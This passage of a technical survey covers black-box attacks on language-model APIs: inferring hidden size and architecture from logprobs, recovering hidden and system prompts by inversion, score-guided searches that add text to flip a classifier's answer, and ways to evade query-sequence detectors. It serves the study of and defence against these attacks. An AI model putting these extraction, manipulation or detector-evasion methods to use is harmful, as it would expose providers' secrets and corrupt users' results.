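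The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues treated this as an upper limit on the hidden size, because faulty outputs can only add dimensions. They guessed that the actual size was 4,096 because developers customarily choose powers of two. But that custom has many exceptions, including babbage-002 with 1,536 and two LLaMA models with 5,120 and 6,656, so the guess is much weaker than the measurement.

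They also showed that once an attacker has the first few thousand lists, each later one takes fewer queries. In the five-token example, an attacker who knows how the lists combine needs only two logits of a new prompt to work out the other three. If A has a logit of 2 and B a logit of 3, then C must have 5, D 1 and E 1. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 4,096, this reduces the number of queries needed for a complete list from 25,000 to about 800.

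Unlike Carlini and colleagues, who concentrated on defences, Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits of the leak outweigh the harm. A competitor who knows the hidden size can't use it to reconstruct W fully or to improve its own model. Customers, on the other hand, can check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them. Every model confines its logits to its own set of possible lists, and even a little further training moves that set. When Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training stage of a small open model, it fitted that stage and none of the others. A customer could therefore interpret changes as follows:

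| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same set of possible lists | No update |
| Different logits, same set | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left W alone |
| The set has changed by a low-rank amount | An update by LoRA, a cheap method of further training |
| The set has changed in general | Further training of the whole model |

The test could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model under another name, but a little further training of the model would defeat the test.

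Finlayson and colleagues make a convincing case for the hidden size, but a less convincing one for attacks that need complete lists of logits, such as the recovery of hidden prompts. They consider these attacks acceptable because people already knew about them and the new method only means they need fewer queries. But the number of queries is one of the main obstacles to these attacks, so lowering it matters.

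Customers can now detect changes to a model without recovering W. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output and compare the average logprob of each candidate token over time. They use averages because logprobs usually vary a little between identical requests. The test can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also uses the first output token and includes tests on live services.

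The shape of the outputs reveals more than their rank does. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last step, so in the two-dimensional example all hidden vectors would lie on a circle. Multiplying by W stretches the circle into an ellipse. Fitting this ellipse would let an attacker narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknown values. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), the same researchers made such a fit for a model with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64. The number of queries grows slightly faster than d³ and the computing time grows as d⁶, so fitting a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long. They consider the fit infeasible for commercial models and propose using the ellipse as a signature that would let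 a provider prove an output came from its model.

### Measuring a model from one logprob per token

All these measurements of the hidden size relied on a logit bias or on complete lists of scores. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack that needs neither. It uses only the logprob of each token the model emits and the time the service takes to reply. This is less access than OpenAI's documentation describes for its general interface, but close to what users got from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

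Without a logit bias, the attacker sees a token's score only when the model happens to choose it. The rank calculation, however, needs a table without gaps, in which the attacker has seen every token under every prompt. NightVision fills the table by a technique that Ellis and colleagues call common-set prompting:

1. The attacker looks for prompts after which almost any token could follow. Short strings of random characters from different scripts work well, because the model has probably never seen them in training. The attacker also sets the temperature to 2, which evens out the probabilities. For one such prompt, this lowered the combined probability of the top 100 tokens from 68% to 14%.
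2. The attacker sends each prompt many times and records every token that appears, with its logprob. Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 prompts and up to a million samples of each.
3. The attacker repeatedly deletes the prompt or token with the most gaps, until the table is complete. Suppose that prompts 1 and 3 have produced tokens A, B and C, while prompt 2 has produced A, C and D. All three prompts share only A and C, but after deleting prompt 2 the attacker can keep A, B and C.
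4. The attacker estimates the rank of the remaining table, which must contain more than d prompts and more than d tokens.

The last step is harder than with nearly complete lists of logits, where the singular values drop abruptly at d. In NightVision's tables they decline smoothly, so Ellis and colleagues look for the point where the decline bends most sharply and round the result up to a multiple of 128, because most models' hidden sizes are multiples of 128.

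In tests on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters, the attack's estimate of the hidden size was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for MoE models. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, came from dense models. One likely reason is that the attack ran out of samples before the table showed all the dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden size is 4,096, the method searched between 1,655 and 3,077 even with the largest budget. An estimate from too few samples is therefore more like a lower limit.

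The attacker then uses response times to estimate the number of layers. When a prompt is very long and the answer is a single token, the server spends most of its time comparing the prompt's tokens with one another in every layer. Ellis and colleagues approximate the response time as

time = β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the hidden size. The constants β and α depend on the hardware and software, and the attacker estimates them from open models with known dimensions. If two models have the same hidden size and one slows down twice as fast as ℓ² grows, it should have twice as many layers. An error in the hidden size carries over, so an estimate of d that is 25% too low makes the estimated number of layers 33% too high.

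To get the total number of parameters, the attacker assumes that the model has the same proportions as a typical LLaMA model. With the default proportions of Ellis and colleagues, the formula is approximately

parameters = 2 · V · d + 13 · L · d²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, this gives 8.03 billion, which is correct. A model with other proportions would give a less accurate result.

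For models above three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, assuming the attacker already knows the hidden size accurately. When Ellis and colleagues instead used NightVision's own estimate of the hidden size for a selection of larger models, the average errors were about 40% for hidden size, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. For models below three billion parameters, the errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%.

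These results are rough and expensive to obtain. The median attack used about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The full budget of 20,000 prompts with a million samples each is 20 billion samples, which would take almost eight months to collect at a thousand per second. To reduce the error in its estimate of the hidden size to 30%, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack by Carlini and colleagues would need for the same model.

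Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single processor of their own, not on a commercial service, and sent timing requests one at a time. On a busy service, a customer's timings would also be affected by queues, network delays and other users' requests in the batch. Common-set prompting cannot work on GPT-6 Astra, because it returns no logprobs. On a service that still returns the logprob of each emitted token, a wealthy attacker could probably learn a model's approximate size, but not its exact dimensions.

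### Recovering a hidden prompt

Besides comparing many prompts to learn about the model, an attacker can try to recover the text of a single unknown prompt from the scores that follow it. This attack is called language model inversion, and its obvious target is the system prompt, which contains an application's hidden instructions.

An early method, Logit2Text, used the complete list of probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improves on it with PILS, which uses the scores for many successive tokens. Later tokens help because a reply tends to echo different parts of the prompt at different points. In one example, the word "afraid" in the hidden prompt could be recovered only when the model wrote "fear".

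Reading the full list of logprobs at every step would be impractical, and the low-rank result makes it unnecessary. The attacker picks d tokens and one reference token, then subtracts the reference token's logprob from each of the others. The d differences are a linear transformation of the hidden vector, so they normally contain the same information as the full list. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Logit2Text needed about 100,000 logprobs per prompt. PILS needs about 4,600 per step, based on the estimate by Finlayson and colleagues, so it can read 21 steps with fewer logprobs than Logit2Text needs for one.

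The attacker then trains a second model, the inverter, to turn these numbers back into text. The researchers started from T5-base, an open model that converts one sequence into another. They gave Llama 2 7B two million known instructions, recorded its scores over up to 32 steps of each reply, and trained the inverter to produce the instruction from the scores. The inverter could also use replies longer than those it was trained on.

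They compared PILS with earlier methods on prompts that it had not seen during training. The table gives the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered word for word:

| Method | What it reads | General instructions | Requests for code | Chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reveal its prompt | Text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit2Text | Scores for one token | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
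| Logit2Text, tuned for Llama 2 Chat | Scores for one token | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Output2Prompt | Text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS | Scores for 64 tokens | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

Only the general instructions came from the same collection as the training data. PILS is clearly better on all three sets, but its results on chat questions show how much it depends on the type of prompt. It also did worse against a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 33% of general instructions, 22% of requests for code and 5% of chat questions with 32 steps. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes its replies less revealing.

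An attacker hardly needs an inverter for the version of Llama 2 without chat training. Such models often repeat the prompt verbatim, and the best of several simple requests recovered 65% of the chat questions, compared with 35% for PILS.

System prompts were much harder to recover than any of these. PILS scored 7.7 and 10.8 BLEU on two collections of them, compared with 79 on general instructions. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Further training on 50 system prompts from each collection helped, but the recovered prompts still shared only about half of their tokens with the originals.

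Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, found the same difficulty with earlier methods. On 500 artificial system prompts, Logit2Text, Output2Prompt and several ways of asking the model directly all failed to recover any prompt exactly. They trained the inverters on only 15,000 prompts, which puts methods that need a lot of data at a disadvantage. Although Output2Prompt uses only text, it got a BLEU score of 21, against 10 for Logit2Text. They did not test PILS.

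PILS also works poorly on models for which the attacker has not trained an inverter. The researchers applied the inverter for Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B, a model from another company, by translating scores through the tokens that both vocabularies share. Output2Prompt did better in this test, with a token overlap of 61% on general instructions against 38% for PILS. An attacker would therefore want to train an inverter for the target model, which requires running that model on a very large number of known prompts. This is cheap for an open model and expensive for a commercial one.

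The attack also needs the scores of several thousand chosen tokens at each step of the reply. According to *Better Language Model Inversion*, a provider can prevent this by removing the logit bias setting. A service that returns only the emitted token's logprob also gives the attacker too few scores, and an application that returns only text gives none. Against such an application, an attacker would have to use a method like Output2Prompt or get the model to repeat its instructions.

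PILS recovers instructions and code at high rates, but an attacker can't use it to read other customers' prompts without the scores from the replies, which the service sends only to those customers. An attacker can get scores that depend on a system prompt, because the operator puts it in front of the attacker's own message. However, PILS does much worse on system prompts than on instructions and code.

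## Can scores alone guide a search for inputs that cause errors?

An attacker can also use scores to find inputs that a model gets wrong. Almost every edit to the input changes the scores slightly, so the attacker can see which edits help while the answer is still correct. A label alone, such as "yes" or "no", would show no progress until the attack succeeded. This search uses only the attacker's own requests to the model, without gradients.

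### Random search on a yes/no classifier

The attacker first needs a number to reduce, which researchers call the loss. For a classifier, a natural choice is the margin between the right answer and its nearest rival:

margin = logit of the right answer − logit of the nearest rival

The model is right while the margin is positive and wrong once it is negative. Logprobs give the same margin as logits. Random search then works as follows:

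1. Query the original input and calculate the margin.
2. Change a few tokens at random.
3. Query the changed input and calculate its margin.
4. Keep the change if the margin has fallen. Otherwise undo it.
5. Go back to step 2, until the margin is negative or the budget runs out.

Suppose a garden centre uses a model to decide whether messages are about plants, and a customer writes "My tomatoes need water". The right answer is "yes". With made-up margins, a search of four queries might look like this:

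| Query | Input | Margin | Probability of "yes" | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original message | 2.0 | 88% | Yes | Starting point |
| 2 | "My" becomes "Our" | 2.3 | 91% | Yes | Undo |
| 3 | "today" added to the original | 0.9 | 71% | Yes | Keep |
| 4 | "need" also becomes "want" | −0.2 | 45% | No | Error found |

An attacker who sees only labels gets "yes" for the first three queries, so they have no reason to prefer the edit in query 3 to the one in query 2. This matters more when an error takes many edits. If it takes five, and a random attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one, an attacker with scores can find them one at a time in about 500 queries. Without any sign of progress, the attacker has to guess all five at once, which takes about 100⁵, or ten billion, queries.

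Real searches are more complicated, because two edits may help only in combination. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts a random search from attacks on image classifiers. At each step, the search changes about a tenth of the numbers that represent the prompt, tries several versions and keeps the best, or keeps the old prompt if none is better. Each search could try up to 5,000 prompts, or 10,000 for the hardest task. In the paper's tests on image generators, the loss came from a separate classifier that judged the generated pictures, so the attacker needed no scores from the generator. Hayes and colleagues also use random search, to choose the other entries in a victim's batch.

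### What labels can still reveal

Attackers who see only labels can avoid blind guessing by starting from an input that the model already misclassifies. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the attacker replaces words with random synonyms until the label flips, then looks for a version closer to the original that still has the wrong label.

Attacks that see only the model's predicted label can work better than attacks that use scores. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT, an older language model, on short film reviews with 100 queries per review. TextFooler, which uses scores, succeeded on 52% of the reviews, while the label-only attacks succeeded on 94%. TextFooler uses scores to rank the words by importance before it replaces them, which is a poor use of queries when few are allowed. With 150 queries, its success rate rose to 73%.

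However, some of the label-only successes are doubtful. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge altered versions of 50 of the reviews. For the texts produced by their own attack, the volunteers chose the original sentiment only 70% of the time. In some of the other cases, the edits may have changed the review's meaning, so the model's new answer may have been correct.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the original text and builds a rough score from labels. It holds a few words fixed, masks others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. If the label stays the same nine times out of ten, the fixed words probably support it, so the attack replaces them. Ten queries thus give one coarse number, while a service that returns scores gives a finer one in a single reply. With 100 queries per text, the attack fooled Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small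 open language model, on 94% of Yahoo questions but only 16% of Yelp reviews. When the model was further trained on each task, the rates fell to 46% and 4%.

A logit bias also makes labels more informative. In the garden example, the best margin after query 3 is 0.9. If the attacker adds 0.9 to the logit of "no" in the next query, a greedy model answers "no" only if the new margin is below 0.9, so one label shows whether the edit helped. The attacker must control the request settings to do this, and someone who only sends a message to the garden centre does not.

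### Letting a local model propose the edits

Most random edits are useless, and testing each one uses a query. An attacker with a local model, called a surrogate, can discard many of them before querying the target. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a white-box attack that used gradients to shortlist edits, then ran the model to find the best one. The new method keeps the second stage, which needs only scores, but shortlists edits by their scores on the surrogate instead of by gradients. The paper uses it mainly to make models produce text that their developers had tried to prevent.

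In one attack on an OpenAI model, a surrogate model scored 8,192 candidates in each round, and the remote model scored only the best 32. The surrogate can be wrong about many candidates because the remote model's scores determine which ones are kept. In a test on open models, the same researchers found that inputs prepared entirely on a 13-billion-parameter surrogate never worked on a related 7-billion-parameter model. The success rate rose to 39% when the search could also query the target, and to 79% when the surrogate was a copy of the target. A surrogate therefore doesn't have to match the target, but a closer match helps a lot.

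The search can also work without gradients. Hayase and colleagues made the original white-box attack about twice as efficient by concentrating on the position in the text where a trial edit had helped most. Because gradients give only a rather weak signal in existing attacks of this kind, they then tried removing them, and this version still outperformed the original by about 30%.

Their results on OpenAI's language models no longer apply, because they inferred scores from how a logit bias changed the reported logprobs, and OpenAI has since removed that effect.

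### FlipJev

More recent evidence comes from Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a developer's question about a document by giving a probability for each permitted answer. It generates no text and returns no logits, but for a yes/no question the margin is ln(P(yes) / P(no)). *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested in October whether a short addition to a document could turn a correct "yes" into "no".

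The attacker in the experiments cannot change the question and may add at most 32 tokens to the end of the document. The added text must not contain any word from a list related to the question. If the question is about sport, for example, the text cannot mention teams or leagues. This is meant to keep "yes" as the right answer.

The search keeps the 16 best additions found so far. In each round it makes 64 new ones by inserting, deleting, replacing or rearranging words, and ranks them mainly by the probability of "no". When an addition pushes this probability above 50%, the search repeats the query three times and accepts the result if at least two of the repeats agree. It then removes any unnecessary words.

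Liu and colleagues chose 20 documents from each of nine collections, using only documents that Jev had classified correctly with a probability of at least 80%. With up to 2,000 queries per document, the search found additions that changed Jev's answer for 58 of the 180 documents, or 32% (95% interval 26% to 40%). Half of the successful searches needed more than 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising at the 2,000-query limit. Of the 58 additions, 50 also worked in at least six of ten new queries, and counting only those lowers the success rate to 28%.

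They also searched for a single addition that would work on a whole collection of documents. They scored each candidate by the average probability of "no" over ten documents, then tested the result on documents not used in the search. These additions flipped the answer on 114 of those 264 documents (43%), whereas a neutral note flipped none.

| Collection | Question | Average length in tokens | Flipped by a search for each document | Unseen documents flipped by one addition |
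|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC questions | About a person? | 15 | 65% | 57% |
| AG News | About sport? | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| DBpedia | About a company? | 66 | 5% | 63% |
| Yahoo questions | About sport? | 86 | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | About chemistry or metallurgy? | 109 | 30% | 67% |
| arXiv abstracts | About computer science? | 261 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 Newsgroups | About space? | 283 | 55% | 42% |
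| Human rights cases | About torture or degrading treatment? | 2,163 | 15% | 57% |
| arXiv papers | About computer science? | 2,831 | 5% | 50% |

An addition made for many documents can do better than one made for a single document, but the search for it also had a much larger budget. It could try 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, which is up to 50,000 queries, or 25 times the budget for one document. Both searches started from a phrase that had done well in earlier tests on emails, and neither budget includes the queries used to find that phrase.

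A smaller experiment shows how much the scores contributed. Liu and colleagues gave three search methods the same starting phrase and 1,500 queries for each of three emails. Random edits without feedback never raised the probability of "no" above 7%. The full search flipped the answer from "yes" to "no" on one email and reached 48% on the other two. A simpler search with feedback also flipped one. The difference is large, though the test covered only three emails. An attacker who saw only labels would still have seen "yes" at 48%. Random edits also would not have produced the failing input that most label-only attacks start from.

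FlipJev is less clear about who could carry out the attack. Liu and colleagues imagine an attacker such as the sender of an email, but a sender normally doesn't see the probabilities that the recipient's software gets from Jev. The sender could open an account with Jev, guess the developer's question and run the search there. Additions carry over to other questions to some extent. When Liu and colleagues tried each addition on the other eight collections, it flipped 18% of the documents on average. The best one flipped between 90% and 100% of the documents in five other collections, but an attacker who can't test it on the real application wouldn't know in advance whether it works there.

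Developers can't rely on a warning in the question either. In a repeat of the test, Liu and colleagues told Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, and the shared additions flipped the answer for 155 of the 264 documents instead of 122. The warning reduced the number of flips on four collections but increased it on the other five. Asking the question in two formats looks more promising. On those five collections, the additions never changed the answer when Jev had to choose between named options. But a search on TREC that targeted the named options found an addition that flipped most answers in both formats.

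### Price, speed and noise

Jev costs about four cents per million input tokens and takes about 0.3 seconds per query. A search of 2,000 queries on an email therefore cost about ten cents and took around two minutes, with six to eight requests running in parallel. At $1 per million tokens, the same search would cost $2.50. The searches for individual documents in the nine collections cost about $25 altogether, or roughly 43 cents per flipped answer.

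Slower models make the search much harder. Maus and colleagues reported that scoring one prompt on a large model could take several minutes. Testing 5,000 prompts one after another, at three minutes each, would take more than ten days.

Rate limits slow an attacker in the same way. In the email tests, Jev's API answered about 65,000 queries an hour. A limit of one query per second would stretch a search of 2,000 queries to 33 minutes and a search of 50,000 to about 14 hours. This would hinder an attacker who needs a new search for every document, but would hardly affect one who can reuse a single addition across many documents.

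Scores also vary between identical requests. For the emails under attack, Jev's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04, so an answer near 50% could flip by chance. Hayase and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.068 in their loss, while the losses of the best and worst candidates they kept usually differed by at least 3. Noise of this size hardly affects the search, but it makes the final result less reliable. When Hayase and colleagues retried their successful inputs, about 90% still worked.

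A provider could add more noise on purpose. The attacker can average it out by repeating queries, but reducing the noise to a quarter takes 16 times as many queries.

Rounding can hide progress when the model is very confident. If an edit reduces the margin from 6 to 5.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.25% to 0.41%, but a service that rounds to whole percentages reports 0% both times. The wrong answer's logprob would change visibly, from −6.0 to −5.5. Jev's API rounds to whole percentages. This did not prevent the attacks in FlipJev, but the paper did not test how many more would have succeeded without rounding.

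### Can a provider notice the search?

A search like FlipJev's sends the same document thousands of times with slightly different endings. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence that looks for such sequences using a neural network trained to recognise similar queries. The defence easily detected the best attacks of the time. The paper also introduced query blinding, a countermeasure in which the attacker disguises the queries so they look less alike.

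Later work has developed both detectors and ways to evade them, mostly for image classifiers. Blacklight stores short fingerprints of every query and flags a new query that matches too many of them. It compares queries from all customers, so an attacker can't avoid it just by opening more accounts. But Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, evaded it with a simple modification of an existing attack. Another attack, OARS, adds random changes to its queries until they get past the detector. A provider can respond by flagging less similar queries too, but then it also flags more innocent customers, such as one who sends successive frames from a security camera.

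Lee and colleagues therefore check the scores as well. An attacker chooses each query according to earlier scores, so the scores in the sequence are related. The frames from a camera also look alike, but the score of one frame doesn't determine what the camera films next. Their detector found all the attack sequences in their tests and raised false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. It also withstood OARS.

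Even a 6% false-alarm rate could be too high in practice. Suppose 100 of 100,000 query sequences are attacks. The detector would catch all 100 but also flag about 6,000 innocent sequences, so 98% of its alarms would be false. A provider could hardly block customers because of such alarms, though it could slow them down or give them coarser scores.

Another method flags accounts that send many inputs with a margin close to zero, because the search moves toward such inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found them is probably close to success already.

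Detectors for language models have had less testing against this kind of search. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which tracks the order of a user's queries within a session and can block them before they reach the model. It targets attempts to extract a system prompt, not attempts to cause wrong classifications. It also doesn't cover attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents, such as altered text on a web page.

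A provider that looks for a search like FlipJev's should be able to spot it easily, because the queries are so similar. On the longer emails, the successful additions were only 2% to 3% as long as the email, so nearly all of the text stayed the same from one query to the next. Jev's API nevertheless answered all but ten of the 47,183 queries in the email searches. An application's developer is in a weaker position, because if the attacker prepares an addition through a separate account, the application receives only the finished document and not the sequence of queries.

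## Does another user's request change the model's output?

The attacks described so far would work even if the attacker were the service's only customer. To read or corrupt another user's request, an attacker needs one request in a batch to affect another. This happens on ordinary servers because computers round their results, but the effect is small and hard to exploit.

Let f(x; b) be the list of logits that the server calculates for request x when the other entries in the batch are b. The server provides batch isolation if

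f(x; b) = f(x; b′)

for every x and for any two choices b and b′ of the other entries, including none at all. The definition uses logits because a server that samples can produce two different replies from the same logits.

Isolation can fail to different degrees. If the logits of x depend only on the number and length of the other requests in the batch, an attacker could learn at most how busy the server is and how long those requests are. To read another user's prompt, the attacker needs logits that depend on the words in that prompt.

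### Dense models in exact arithmetic

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a dense transformer would satisfy the definition if computers didn't round. Most of its work consists of matrix multiplication. The server collects the vectors of all the tokens in the batch in one table, with a row for each token, and multiplies the table by a matrix of weights. Suppose that Alice's token has the vector (1, 2), Bob's has (3, 1), and the weight matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1):

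- Alice's result is (1·2 + 2·1, 1·0 + 2·1) = (4, 2).
- Bob's result is (3·2 + 1·1, 3·0 + 1·1) = (7, 1).

If Bob sends a different request and his vector becomes (5, 5), his result changes to (15, 5), but Alice's is still (4, 2) because none of his numbers appear in her sums.

The other operations also process each row separately. Normalization rescales each token's vector using only the entries of that vector. Attention, the step in which tokens draw on earlier text, uses only tokens from the same request. Since no step mixes requests, the model as a whole doesn't either. Standard language models have no layer that averages over the batch, and adding one would break this isolation.

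### Why the order of addition matters

Real computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

A model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each entry of each vector. It usually runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), whose many cores work in parallel. The programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, called kernels, add the numbers in an order that keeps the cores busy. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains how this order depends on the batch.

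In normalization, each core can handle whole rows if the batch is large. If there are fewer rows than cores, some cores would be idle, so a kernel may split each row between several cores and combine their partial sums. In the example, one core adding the numbers from left to right gets 100. If one core takes the 100 and another adds the two small numbers, the combined result is 101. Alice therefore gets a different result on a quiet server than on a busy one, even though her numbers are the same.

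Matrix multiplication works similarly. A kernel typically divides the result into tiles and gives each tile to one core. A 1,024 by 1,024 result contains only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU, so the kernel may also split the sums inside each tile. For small batches, the kernel may use different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order.

In attention, the order of additions can also depend on how the server splits a request. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs four blocks. Under chunked prefill, other users' requests can affect where the server splits a prompt, and therefore how the kernel groups the additions.

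The operations in a language model's forward pass generally repeat exactly if the whole batch is the same. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from the random timing of the GPU's cores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also distinguishes a calculation that is repeatable for a given batch from a batch-invariant one, which gives the same result in every batch. A customer can't see or control the rest of the batch, so the variation looks random from outside.

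### From a rounding error to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a small change in the logits has no visible effect unless the two leading tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, their logits differ by ln(0.500 / 0.499), or about 0.002. A rounding difference of 0.003 in favour of "butter" makes the model choose "butter" instead. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of the recipe may also be different.

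The same rounding difference has less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, increasing the gap between their logits by 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in four open models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They ran test questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 with other randomly chosen questions, with 50 runs per configuration, on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei processor. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 10% and 90%. The results were similar for all four processors, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

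The variation also appeared between runs with the same batch size, so the number of requests can't be the only cause. The lengths of the neighbouring questions probably also mattered, since they change the size of the tables, but Fu and colleagues didn't test length separately from wording.

### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model, at temperature 0. It received 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and eight with "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. Differences in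 rounding were therefore enough to explain the variation in this test, even though Qwen3-235B-A22B is an MoE model.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the two leading logits must be for batching to change the top token. They ran text through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small dense model, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Repeating the unbatched run as a control never changed a token. In float16, a 16-bit number format, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%). All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart.

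The number format makes a large difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three formats on one GPU:

| Format | Smallest change in the gap between the top two logits | Changed tokens out of 32,640 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 45 (0.14%) |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 320 (0.98%) |

The count for float16 differs from the earlier 62, apparently because the two tests used different GPUs. Bfloat16, a common format for running language models, stores three fewer binary digits of precision than float16, so its steps are eight times as large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar difference for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On two mathematics tests and three sets of programming problems, the standard deviation of the top token's probability across batch sizes was 0.2 to 0.5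 percentage points in bfloat16 and less than 0.1 in float16.

Even a low flip rate per token adds up over a long answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a version of the small model on school mathematics problems and compared its answers to 256 questions at batch sizes of 1 and 32, in bfloat16. About 0.65% of the tokens flipped, but 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere. If flips occur independently, an answer of average length (119 tokens) has a chance of 1 − 0.9935¹¹⁹, or about 54%, of containing at least one, which is consistent with this result.

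Larger models are affected too. In rougher tests with weights compressed to 4 bits, the flip rate was 1.04% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.42% for Mistral-7B. An earlier study that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite found rates of 0.3% to 1.3% across five models.

These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. For texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at about 54% of positions with batch sizes of 8 and 16, but at no positions with a batch size of 32. For texts of 512 tokens, it didn't change at any of the three batch sizes because the kernels happened to use the same order of addition. Someone who tested only that length would have wrongly concluded that the server was batch-invariant.

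The two 2026 studies also report different effects for larger batches. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost no effect between 2 and 64, with identical statistics at 16, 32 and 64. Both may be right, because Fu and colleagues measured the spread of results over many runs with assorted neighbours, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a run of the same text alone. The latter also used texts of equal length.

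### What an attacker could learn about the server

Rounding can reveal a server's hardware and software. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one combination of GPU and software, 50% on another and 56% on a third.

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used such differences to identify the set-up from a model's scores. They asked a known model for random words, split each reported score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on the patterns. With 256 requests per set-up, the classifier distinguished 18 combinations of GPU, number format and kernel with 84% accuracy, compared with 6% for guessing. On cloud GPUs running SGLang, it reached 99% for 16 combinations.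 The method was much less reliable on models outside the training set. In a test with four number formats, average accuracy on those models ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Wimbauer and colleagues did the same from text alone, so hiding the scores doesn't prevent it. At temperature 0, 113 prompts were enough to identify the serving software, the attention kernel and the GPU every time. At higher temperatures, average accuracy fell to between 76% and 80% for the serving software and as low as 46% for the attention kernel. An attacker could use this to look for known security flaws in the software. However, the attacker first needs reference copies of the possible set-ups, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible to obtain for the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

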